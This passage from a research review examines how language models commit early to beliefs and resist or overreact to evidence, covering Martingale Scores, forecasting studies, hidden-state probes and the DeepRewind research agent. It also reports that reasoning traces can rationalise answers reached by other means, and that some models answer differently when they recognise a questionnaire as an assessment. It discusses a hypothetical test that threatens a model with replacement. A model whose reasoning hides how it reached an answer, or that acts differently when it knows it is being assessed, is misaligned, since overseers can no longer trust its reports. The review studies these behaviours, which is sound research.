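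| 4 to 1 (correct) | 94% | 50% | 0 |
| 16 to 1 | 98% | 20% | −6.6 points |

*Changes from a starting belief of 80%, averaged over many cases in which the 80% is justified.*

A reasoner that gives the clue too little weight drifts up from 80% and down from 20%, which makes the slope positive. One that gives it too much weight drifts back towards the middle, which makes the slope negative. The score can detect this partial freezing but not total freezing, because a reasoner that ignores the evidence completely never moves and so gets the same score as an ideal observer. It also can't detect a uniform shift, such as every belief rising by 5 points, because the constant absorbs it.

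### Scores for six models

He and colleagues tested six models that newer ones have since surpassed: GPT-4o, two from DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Some questions asked for forecasts of real events, and others used opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The rest asked the model to act as a conference official and decide whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

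The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They did this with no special prompt, with a prompt to consider that they might be wrong, and with a prompt to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning as a judge and gave a probability after each step.

Scores were positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, and the difference from zero was statistically significant in 48 of them. Each score describes a single step, so small values can compound. If the slope stayed at 0.10 for six steps, a belief that started 20 points from the average would end about 35 points from it.

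| Prompt | Forecasts | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

*Average chain-of-thought scores over the six models, calculated from the results of He and colleagues.*

The critical-thinking prompt barely changed the overall average, which He and colleagues report as 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 with no prompt. Judging by the table, the prompt helped somewhat with forecasts and hardly at all elsewhere.

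The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the name "entrenchment". Ordering a model to argue only for its existing belief should produce the highest scores, and it did for forecasts and opinions. For paper decisions, however, three of the six models had negative scores, the only negative scores in the chain-of-thought results. Perhaps the one-sided reasoning pushed nearly every paper towards the same verdict, so the beliefs furthest from that verdict had the most room to move. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper decisions, but this matches their individual scores only if the negative ones are counted as positive. With the correct signs, the average is 0.057.

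Debate also changed the scores. When models debated forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, whereas all 18 were positive when they debated papers.

In forecasting, setups with higher Martingale Scores were less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The Martingale Score is therefore a useful warning sign, but this result doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. A model that knows little about a question may both reason in one direction and forecast badly. The researchers did not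 demonstrate a link between the Martingale Score and accuracy for paper decisions.

### Other ways to get a positive score

A model that hedges too much at first can get a positive score without resisting any evidence. Suppose its knowledge justifies 80% on some questions and 20% on others, but its hedged opening sentences read as 70% and 30%. As the model explains its answers, the readings move to 80% and 20%. High readings rise and low ones fall, so the slope is positive even though only the hedging has changed.

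*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that an ideal observer's next change of belief is zero on average from its own point of view, but that someone who already knows the truth can expect the observer's belief in the true answer to rise. If a model's favoured answers are right more often than its stated confidence implies, good reasoning should therefore strengthen them on average. An ideal observer would have stated the higher confidence from the beginning, so the error is in the model's initial confidence, not in how it treats what comes later.

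The judge may add to the problem. It was given all the reasoning steps at once and assigned a probability to each, so the ending could have influenced its rating of the beginning. Suppose a model's belief starts at 50% and moves to 70% or 30% equally often. If the ending pulls the judge's first rating slightly towards it, the judge will put the start at perhaps 54% or 46%. The ratings will then rise whenever they start above 50% and fall whenever they start below it, so the changes will look predictable even if the model is reasoning perfectly.

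He et al. checked their judge against three other models and two people, and the ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88. The ratings therefore aren't peculiar to GPT-4o, but all the raters used the same procedure to rate the steps and could share this error. The instructions also asked the judge for its own estimate as an outside observer, which may differ from what the model believed.

Ordinary measurement error works in the other direction. If a belief stays at 50% but the judge first reads it as 55% and then as 50%, the unusually high reading seems to precede a fall. For an ideal observer whose beliefs the judge measures with random error, the expected slope is:

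slope = −(variance of the errors) ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the errors)

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated such an observer in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* and found an average score of −0.035, when it should have been zero. Random errors may therefore have made the models in He and colleagues' study look less entrenched than they were. The errors from hedged openings and from reading ahead would have made them look more entrenched, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

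In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) read token probabilities instead of using a judge. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the early drift disappeared when the researchers put five answers the model had given separately into the prompt. The early drift violated the martingale property, but it came from repeating a question, not from resisting contrary evidence.

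### When the evidence comes from outside

The same caution applies to He and colleagues' results, since their models mostly worked through information they already had. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test responses to new outside evidence, which the definition of lock-in requires.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) assembled 1,613 pairs, each matching a forecasting question with a later news item. They asked six small open models for a forecast with and without the news, then compared each change with how far the combined forecast on the website Metaculus had moved over the same period. The models' changes were much too small by this standard.

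That looks more like freezing, but the comparison is uneven because the human forecasters could follow everything that happened between the two dates, while the model was given one news item. Human forecasters aren't ideal observers either. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) used data on more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found that individual forecasts moved 20% more than the resulting gain in certainty justified.

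### Biochemical experiments

The strongest evidence against entrenchment comes from Akke and colleagues. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction or the best variant of a protein. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and received their real results from published data. A judge model read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option, such as a solvent, was to be in the best combination.

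Akke and colleagues corrected the Martingale Score for random measurement error. They compared each change of belief with the second-to-last reading before it, because the last reading contains some of the same error as the change. In the simulation, this brought the ideal observer's score back to about zero. The models' corrected scores were negative in every round, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

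A second measure, from Augenblick and Rabin, gave the same result. It compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief, *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For an ideal observer, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both come up heads starts with a belief of 25%, so their uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. If the first toss is heads, the belief goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, the belief goes straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty. Underreaction to evidence produces too little movement, as does confirmation bias if it is strong enough, whereas overreaction produces too much.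 Akke and colleagues found too much movement in their models.

Prior knowledge made little difference. When Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry in one version of the tasks with meaningless categories such as cars and trees, their models overreacted about as much as before, so it is unlikely that He and colleagues found entrenchment simply because their models knew more about the subject. The more important difference is probably that Akke and colleagues' models received real results between measurements. Those models were also newer, and the measurements came from separate rounds instead of successive steps of one argument.

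The strength of the evidence may matter too. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. A handful of noisy experiments is weak evidence about which of thousands of combinations is best. A model could overreact to it and still underreact to a decisive result, so the finding rules out entrenchment in these tasks but not in general.

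The problem with stated confidence affects this finding too. Akke and colleagues found that the beliefs their judge extracted were overconfident, and could not tell whether the model or the judge was the source. If a belief reads as 90% when only 60% is justified, later evidence will tend to bring it down, which makes the slope negative. Their correction removes errors that vary randomly between rounds but not a constant exaggeration. Both studies may have partly measured how models express themselves, too cautiously at the start of an argument and too boldly after a few experiments.

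As a check, the researchers also inferred beliefs from which experiments the models chose, and again found overreaction. This gives the finding some support, but a model may try a new ingredient to learn about it without thinking it is the best. Treating every choice as a belief would then exaggerate how often the model changed its mind.

The models did get stuck in another way, by repeatedly proposing experiments close to ones already in their context, even though their reasoning usually mentioned exploring. When Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results and left the model with only a statistical tool trained on them, it chose more uncertain candidates. A narrow search can therefore look like attachment to a hypothesis even when the model's beliefs are changing too much.

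### How much evidence stands behind a belief

All these measures start from a probability, but the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* separates the content of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its weight, meaning how many new observations it is worth. If nothing else is known about a coin, an observer who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

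(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in two coin tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first observer's estimate rises to 60% and the second's only to 51%. The second estimate changes less because that observer has more evidence, not because they are unwilling to change their estimate.

The researchers gave nine open models evidence from earlier tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, followed by the same 16 new tosses. They used how far the new tosses moved each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses the earlier evidence counted as. For an ideal observer, 64 earlier tosses count as 64 in either form. For the models, they counted as 20 to 53 when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64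 than the smallest ones.

On one of the questions, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B treated a record of 64 tosses as if it were worth 38 tosses, and a summary of the same tosses as if it were worth 151. If 75% of the old tosses were heads and only four of the 16 new ones are, an ideal observer's estimate should fall to about 65%. At those weights, the model's would fall to about 60% after the record and 70% after the summary. The model would seem to overreact in one test and freeze in the other, even though the evidence was identical.

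The researchers argue that the models keep no running count of the evidence but work out a new estimate from the text each time they answer, so the form of the text affects how firmly they hold the answer. In support of this account, when three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the full record. Among leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms close to the correct weight, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the full record.

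The effect could distort any experiment in which a model works from notes on its earlier findings. If the model then revises its beliefs too little, the notes may have given the old evidence extra weight, even if the model doesn't otherwise tend to resist revision. Repeating the experiment with the full record instead of the notes would show whether the notes were responsible.

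## What reasoning traces and internal states show about commitment

Most of the experiments so far inferred a model's belief from its answers, but answers alone can't show when the model settled on that belief. In the cyberattack cases, a model that named the same group at every turn may have fixed on it at the start, or may have reconsidered each time and returned to it. Researchers have therefore looked at two things that change while a model works: the token probabilities along its reasoning trace, and its hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token.

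### Committed failure and the commitment point

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways reasoning goes wrong. In committed failure, a model takes a wrong path early and stays on it. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles on a path, and signs of doubt build up until the end.

At each token, the researchers measured how unsure the model was about what to write next, for instance by the gap between its two most probable tokens. They summarised these measures over the first 128 tokens of a trace, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and trained a simple classifier to predict from each summary whether the final answer would be wrong. If an early stretch predicts failure better than the whole trace does, the commitment point is where the most predictive stretch ends. If the whole trace predicts best, there is no commitment point, and the failures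 count as persistent uncertainty.

The study covered 23 model-dataset pairs, with questions on mathematics, science and programming. Fourteen showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. An early stretch of the trace did better than the whole trace in all 14 committed pairs. The whole trace did better in six of the other nine, and the remaining three were close to a tie.

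The count of 14 out of 14 follows from the definition, because the researchers classed a pair as committed when an early stretch predicted failure better. They also picked the best of several stretches, and chance alone will often put one of them ahead. The advantage averaged only 0.013 on a score with a maximum of 1, and it was within the margin of error in most of the 14 pairs.

An early peak has another possible explanation. Suppose a model is uncertain which formula to use, chooses the wrong one, and then writes 1,500 tokens of routine arithmetic. Averaging over the arithmetic will dilute the signal from the early uncertainty, whether or not the model would have switched formulas if prompted.

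Asking a model the same question several times may help catch even committed failures, although a committed model would be expected to repeat its mistake. Thoria and colleagues had three models answer graduate-level science questions 15 times each. Agreement among the 15 answers predicted failure much better than the uncertainty in a single trace did (about 0.78 against 0.42). One of the three was Gemma 4 31B, whose failures on these questions counted as committed. Each of its runs may still have settled early, but apparently not always on the same wrong answer.

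### Similarity across repeated runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared a model's hidden states across repeated runs to look for signs that the runs had settled. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times. At every step, the model wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. The researchers recorded the hidden state, a list of numbers, at the end of each step and calculated how similar it was across the ten runs, with 1 meaning that the lists point in exactly the same direction. They treat high similarity as a sign that the runs have settled, which they call representational commitment.

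The more alike the hidden states were at step 4, the less the ten runs differed in length (r = −0.35). This correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. Mehta and Datta found it by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the number of combinations tested. The correlation was stronger in Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.65) and when Llama answered a different set of questions (−0.83).

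Overlap in retrieved text explains much of the link between similar hidden states and stable behaviour. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text in their context, so their hidden states will be similar and they will probably continue in similar ways. This overlap predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, they detected no link between hidden states and stability. The original link also appeared only on the easier questions (−0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones).

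Similarity between hidden states did not indicate whether the answer was right. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that Llama nearly always got right and 0.93 on the 21 it consistently got wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison may be unreliable because it seems to rest on strict marking, which put Llama's accuracy at about 70%. In a later experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, more lenient marking put it at 92% and left only four questions consistently wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong on the 21 questions were therefore probably right but worded differently.

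Even with better marking, stability would not be evidence of lock-in, because ten runs that reach the same conclusion from clear evidence are as stable as ten that share a mistake. An ideal observer given the same evidence each time would be the most stable of all. Mehta and Datta also acknowledge that they never observed a model rejecting a correction.

The researchers tried to produce commitment by telling Llama, after step 3, to commit to a strategy, follow it through, and not change it or start over. In a comparison condition, they added neutral text of the same length.

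| | Nothing added | Neutral text | Told to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states at step 4 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

*Results from Mehta and Datta. Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.*

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with no added text, though the 15% reduction may be due to chance. Accuracy didn't improve, because an instruction to stay on a path contains no information about whether the path is right. There was also little room for improvement. Llama was consistently right on 89 questions without the instruction, and with it stayed consistently right on 88 of them, while the four questions it had consistently got wrong stayed wrong.

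### Whether the trace leads to the answer or justifies it

A model may have an answer before it writes any reasoning, in which case the trace justifies a choice instead of leading to it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites their results as evidence that traces may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

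In another test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and check whether the trace mentions it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a figure under 20%, apparently for the same study, and adds that models trained to reason are still more faithful than others.

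In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to predict a model's final answer from the last token before its reasoning began. Across five small models, the probes told a future "yes" from a future "no" 99 to 100% of the time when the question was whether a statement contained an anachronism, compared with 50% for guessing. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the figure was only 69 to 88%.

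Cox and colleagues then shifted the hidden states towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. Many answers flipped, and the traces often changed to match. In one case, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion. In other cases, the model stated true premises but gave an answer that didn't follow from them. The shift continued until the end of the response, so it may have partly affected the final answer directly.

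Decisions to act show a similar pattern. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could usually predict from two models' hidden states whether they would call a tool, before either wrote any reasoning. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3 4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed its hidden states towards using a tool, it argued in its reasoning trace that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response, and then set it.

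In both studies, the researchers forced the change from outside. The results show that a trace can justify an answer the model didn't reach by reasoning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### How early the answer settles

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that how early a model's answer can be detected in its internal states depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. They compared a probe with a second model that had to identify the answer from only the trace so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the written steps helped the model reach its answer.

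In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. These traces contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step as the rest. R1's written reconsiderations usually appeared on questions where its hidden states were also unsettled.

A simpler method is to interrupt the model after every sentence and make it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 4B and found that its answer changed on only 32% of questions, with about 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. The answer stayed the same throughout in 98% of cases where the model had to choose a tool, but in only 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of problems with numerical answers.

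The study's title claims more than this evidence supports. Someone who checks a sum and finds it correct keeps the same answer, but they learn that the check was unnecessary only after doing it. The researchers did show that much of the checking could be cut, because stopping when a probe indicated that the answer had settled saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

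Some decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that can act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of its reasoning, its choice was hardly more predictable from its hidden states than from the text alone. By the end, the choice was almost perfectly predictable, though a probe at that point may just be detecting the conclusion the model has just written.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model simple arithmetic questions that required a few lines of text before the verdict. On average, the model's preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came about 37 to 54 tokens into the response. In eight cases, the preference had settled on the wrong answer.

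### Early answers and flawed reasoning

If early answers cause harm, traces that begin with one should contain more flaws. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, made the model answer several times at each, and recorded how often it gave its eventual answer. They call confidence premature if this share is high from the start instead of rising. On common-sense questions, traces with premature confidence contained an average of 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 in the others. On three harder sets of questions, the difference was only about 10 to 30%.

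Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, counted the flaws, and its judgement may not be reliable. Gai and colleagues illustrate the most common flaw, a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, with a question about which idea a man called James would *not* like. According to the trace, James would probably favour option D, and the model answers A. The researchers call this a contradiction, but rejecting D is consistent with a question about what James would not like.

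Their training experiment provides stronger evidence that settling early can reduce accuracy. They rewarded models for confidence that grew gradually and penalised high confidence at the start. On hard puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, this more than tripled accuracy compared with ordinary training, a gain of 42 percentage points. However, they measured confidence in the correct answer during training, so the reward also encouraged progress towards that answer.

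### An early answer can still be easy to change

Cox and colleagues also replaced models' reasoning with either an ellipsis or a misleading argument for the opposite answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers seldom depended on the reasoning. But on the anachronism questions, where the probes could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance, the misleading argument changed more than half of the answers in every model. Those answers formed early but were easy to change, which is the opposite of lock-in. The models may have followed the argument more readily because it was presented as their own reasoning.

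Probes could also give an independent way to locate what Kruglanski calls crystallization. Researchers could wait until a probe shows a stable answer, insert a contrary clue, and compare its effect with that of the same clue inserted earlier. If the model had frozen, the late clue would shift its answer less than it should. Researchers would need clues of known strength to judge how large the shift should be.

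In the closest existing result, which Thoria and colleagues cite, Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) found that altering a model's hidden states had the most effect before the model committed. But altering hidden states differs from giving the model a reason to change its answer.

### Undoing an early commitment with DeepRewind

A system can limit the damage from early commitment without establishing why the model committed early. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to Open Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web and writes reports. As the agent works, DeepRewind keeps a graph of the agent's sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, and links each item to the ones it depends on.

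When the agent is about to accept a conclusion, GPT-4o estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: how far accepting it would narrow the competing hypotheses, how much contrary information would be lost, and how much work it would take to undo. DeepRewind combines them as follows:

risk = average of the three estimates × (1 − chance that later research will expose a mistake)

DeepRewind blocks the conclusion if the risk is above 0.35. If the estimates average 0.8 and there is a 50% chance of discovering a mistake later, the risk is 0.40 and the agent has to keep looking. If that chance is 80%, the risk is 0.16 and the conclusion is allowed. DeepRewind also blocks any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief close to 50%.

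In one example, the agent compares new nuclear power with renewables and storage as a route to reliable, affordable net-zero electricity. It gives the case for renewables a probability of 62% and is about to make that its main conclusion. DeepRewind recommends searching for evidence on reliability in extreme weather before drawing that conclusion.

DeepRewind checks conclusions the agent has already accepted against new evidence as it arrives. It withdraws a conclusion when a sufficiently strong and reliable source contradicts it and the calculated belief in it falls below 50%. It then follows the links in the graph and marks as out of date the plans and draft passages that relied on the conclusion, but keeps findings that have independent support. This rollback follows fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on whether a language model accepts the correction.

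The researchers tested four models on two collections of 100 research tasks. On average, DeepRewind raised recall (the share of expected findings that appeared in the report) by 3.6 percentage points and precision (the share of reported findings that matched the expected ones) by 3.1. It added 14% to the running time. The researchers also report 59.1% fewer premature commitments, meaning accepted conclusions that later evidence in the same run contradicted. That figure matches the average of three GPT-4o experiments, which each gave the agent a different starting hypothesis.

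| GPT-4o with | Recall, DRBench | Recall, LiveDRBench | Premature commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 16.2% | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Blocking and rollback | 19.6% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

*Results from Abaskohi and colleagues on the two collections of tasks. Premature commitments are a share of all accepted conclusions.*

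The last column shows almost no benefit from rollback because its measure still counts a conclusion as premature after DeepRewind has withdrawn it. Recall is a fairer comparison. On DRBench, rollback alone raised recall by 1.6 points and blocking alone raised it by 2.8, so preventing a premature conclusion helped more than repairing one.

The rate of premature commitments is also a poor measure of lock-in. An agent that accepted a conclusion and then avoided all contrary evidence would have a rate of zero. The unmodified agent's rate of 31.7% means that it often concluded too early, but the rate doesn't measure whether it kept those conclusions after contrary evidence came in.

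A more direct test planted evidence before the agent began. When this evidence contradicted the proposition under investigation, the unmodified agent avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 38% of runs, compared with 76% for the agent with DeepRewind. This test measures seizing, which DeepRewind clearly reduced.

DeepRewind depends on a complete graph, which language models help to build. If a link is missing, a passage that relies on a withdrawn claim stays in the draft. Abaskohi and colleagues found such failures, and also cases where GPT-4o seemed to underestimate how much would depend on a conclusion. They had no correct values to check its estimates against, so the evidence for the system comes from the finished reports and from counts of contradicted conclusions.

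## Whether the account holds for systems without motives or stakes

DeepRewind can withdraw a hasty conclusion whatever caused it, but the cause matters to whether Kruglanski's theory applies to language models, because the theory attributes seizing and freezing to a desire for an answer. People have reasons to want answers: thinking tires them, deadlines pass and mistakes embarrass them. A model may have no such stakes, meaning good or bad consequences that matter to the reasoner itself.

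Someone who says that models have a need for closure could mean that they behave as if they had one, that something inside them plays the role the need plays in people, or that they want closure. Each claim requires different evidence.

### Behaving, functioning and wanting

The claim about behaviour requires only that the theory predict what models do. Early commitment alone wouldn't be enough. It would have to increase under the conditions that raise the need for closure in people, and models would have to show the crossover from the jury experiments. The best case for the claim is that parts of the pattern have appeared separately. Claude Opus 5 ended some searches too soon, GPT-5.1 kept conclusions that new facts had invalidated, and Gemma became more confident when it could see its own answer. But nobody has found all the parts in one model, or changed them by varying something that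 resembles the need.

The claim about function requires an internal state with the right causes and effects, but that state wouldn't have to feel like anything. Kruglanski and Webster describe the need for closure both as a state that situations can evoke and as a stable difference between individuals. A counterpart in a model would have to rise under pressure, fall once the model had an answer, and be stronger in some models than in others. Altering it should change seizing and freezing together.

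Training could plausibly produce such a state. *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function* (Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, 2020) argues that people rationalise their decisions because doing so helps them act. An AI agent that reopened every decision would never finish a long task, so training on long tasks might favour a state that protects decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues found hidden states that predict whether a model will call a tool, and changed the decision by altering those states. Nobody has tested whether such a state also responds to pressure or makes a model less open to evidence.

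Showing that a model wants closure would require evidence that having an answer matters to it. For example, the model might look for new ways to get an answer when the usual ones fail, or give up something else it values to get one. The claim that a model wants closure is most plausible under functionalism, the philosophical view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. A state that made a model seek answers flexibly, avoid uncertainty and protect its conclusions would then be a desire for closure, even if uncertainty never felt unpleasant to the model.

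*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects to words like "confabulation" for a model's errors because they imply agency and an attitude to truth. The same objection applies to "want". It is a good reason not to infer from the word that a model has a desire, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one.

Some evidence counts against a general push towards certainty in language models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models can infer what people are thinking but don't do so spontaneously to reduce uncertainty. The paper notes that resolving uncertainty is a priority for brains that have to decide whether to fight or flee, whereas GPT models don't have to make such decisions. The models tested are much older than those of 2026, and training could have changed this behaviour since.

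### Deadlines, noise, fatigue and fear of being wrong

Researchers can give a model a deadline by limiting how many tokens it may write or by merely telling it that time is short. A token limit reduces the computation the model can do. Writing a reasoning trace almost eliminated Qwen3 32B's bias gap, so cutting a trace short would probably make a model seem more fixed on its early answer, whether or not it has a motive for closure. If the model is told about the limit, stopping early is also sensible planning.

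Telling a model it has a deadline, without limiting its tokens, doesn't change how much computation it can use. If the model then answered sooner, limited capacity would be a poor explanation, but the model might have interpreted the deadline as a request for a short answer. It would be stronger evidence for the need-for-closure account if the model also became more confident than the evidence justified, because a deadline doesn't imply that the answer should be more confident.

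Noise raises the need for closure in people because it makes thinking unpleasant. The obvious counterpart for a model is irrelevant text in its context, which makes the relevant text harder to use. This can cause mistakes without the model finding anything unpleasant. For example, Qwen3.5 9B seemed to lose track of long conversations in Xu and colleagues' puzzles.

In a language model, "fatigue" amounts to the same thing as "noise", because only the context grows as a conversation continues. The model's parameters are the same after 100,000 tokens as after ten, and copying the whole text into a new conversation gives practically the same probabilities. In people, causes as different as a noisy printer and an examination had the effects Kruglanski predicted, which supports his account. The same argument is weaker for models, since long conversations and cluttered documents may have the same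 effect just because both add text to process. Deleting the earlier text also removes its influence on a model at once, whereas a tired student stays tired when a new task begins.

Fear of being wrong usually lowers people's need for closure. If a model answers more carefully after a warning that an expert will review its answer, that isn't evidence that it fears being wrong. People write more carefully when they expect a review, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. The warning also works as an instruction to take care.

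Models react to signs that someone is assessing them. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared models' answers when a screening questionnaire was recognisable and when it was not. The o1 models' answers shifted least on the mental health questionnaires and most on one about alcohol, where scores fell out of the hazardous range when the questionnaire was recognisable. The GPT-4o models' answers shifted a lot on mental health, but only slightly or in the opposite direction on alcohol. If a single fear of being judged caused these shifts, they should have been more uniform.

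### Telling limited capacity from a motive

Most of these manipulations make a model's task harder, so worse performance may show only that the task exceeded the model's capacity. The same problem arises with people, and *Determinants of task performance and invested effort* (2008) tried to separate capacity from motive. The researchers varied capacity through task difficulty, and the need for closure through time pressure, noise and fear of error. They found that the effect of the need for closure on effort depended on how much capacity people had relative to the task.

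The number of searches a model runs or the length of its reasoning trace is a rough counterpart to effort. A model that uses its whole budget and still fails has probably reached a limit. One that stops with most of its budget left and performs well when told to continue had unused capacity. Braitsch and colleagues' models could have requested more test results but didn't, which looks more like the second case, although training that favours short interactions would have the same effect.

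Webster's experiment with the comedy video may be the best one to adapt, because expecting a comedy uses little or no mental capacity. A researcher could tell a model, in sentences of the same length, that its next task will be either dull or interesting, and measure whether it settles on an answer to the current task sooner when the next one is described as interesting. Limited capacity couldn't easily explain a difference, but imitation could if people in the training text hurry through a task when something better is coming.

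### Whether anything can threaten a model

Rokeach held that threat makes people cling to an absolute authority. To threaten a model, a researcher might send it abusive messages, warn it that the company will replace it, or attack a belief that many of its other beliefs depend on. The abuse and the warning need not be harder to process than a neutral message of the same length, so limited capacity is a weaker explanation here than it was for noise. Imitation is a stronger explanation, since many people and fictional machines in stories and arguments become defensive when threatened.

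Assuming that a warning of replacement threatens a model also begs the question. Replacement threatens only something that has a stake in continuing, and the experiment would have to establish whether a model has one. A defensive reply wouldn't be enough to show this, because a model can write one for a character.

On Rokeach's account, a model under threat should trust its preferred authority more and check that authority's statements against one another less. Researchers could test this by giving a model two incompatible statements from the same source, with and without the threat, and recording how often it notices the conflict. When Sokol and colleagues attacked models' central beliefs, the models gave those beliefs up, which is not how Rokeach expected threatened people to respond.

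Rokeach's account of structure doesn't depend on threat, however. A model's beliefs could be isolated from one another and tied to an authority even if nothing could frighten it, perhaps because it learned them from separate texts. Researchers could therefore test the structural half of the theory without first deciding whether models have stakes.

### Explanations that need no motive

The simplest alternative is that a model's first answer influences later ones just by being in its context. This doesn't explain why the model would repeat the answer instead of correcting it. Gemma repeated its first answer in some trials and corrected it in others. The explanation predicts lock-in only if we also assume that answers in the training text usually agree with what their writers said earlier.

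*A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception* (Stocker and Simoncelli, 2008) offers a more precise proposal, from research on vision. It models an experiment in which people watched moving dots, said whether they were drifting to the left or right of a mark, and sometimes then estimated the exact angle. Their estimates were too far from the mark, on the side they had chosen.

An ideal observer would make the estimate by considering both possibilities and weighting each by its probability:

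estimate = P(right) × estimate if right + P(left) × estimate if left

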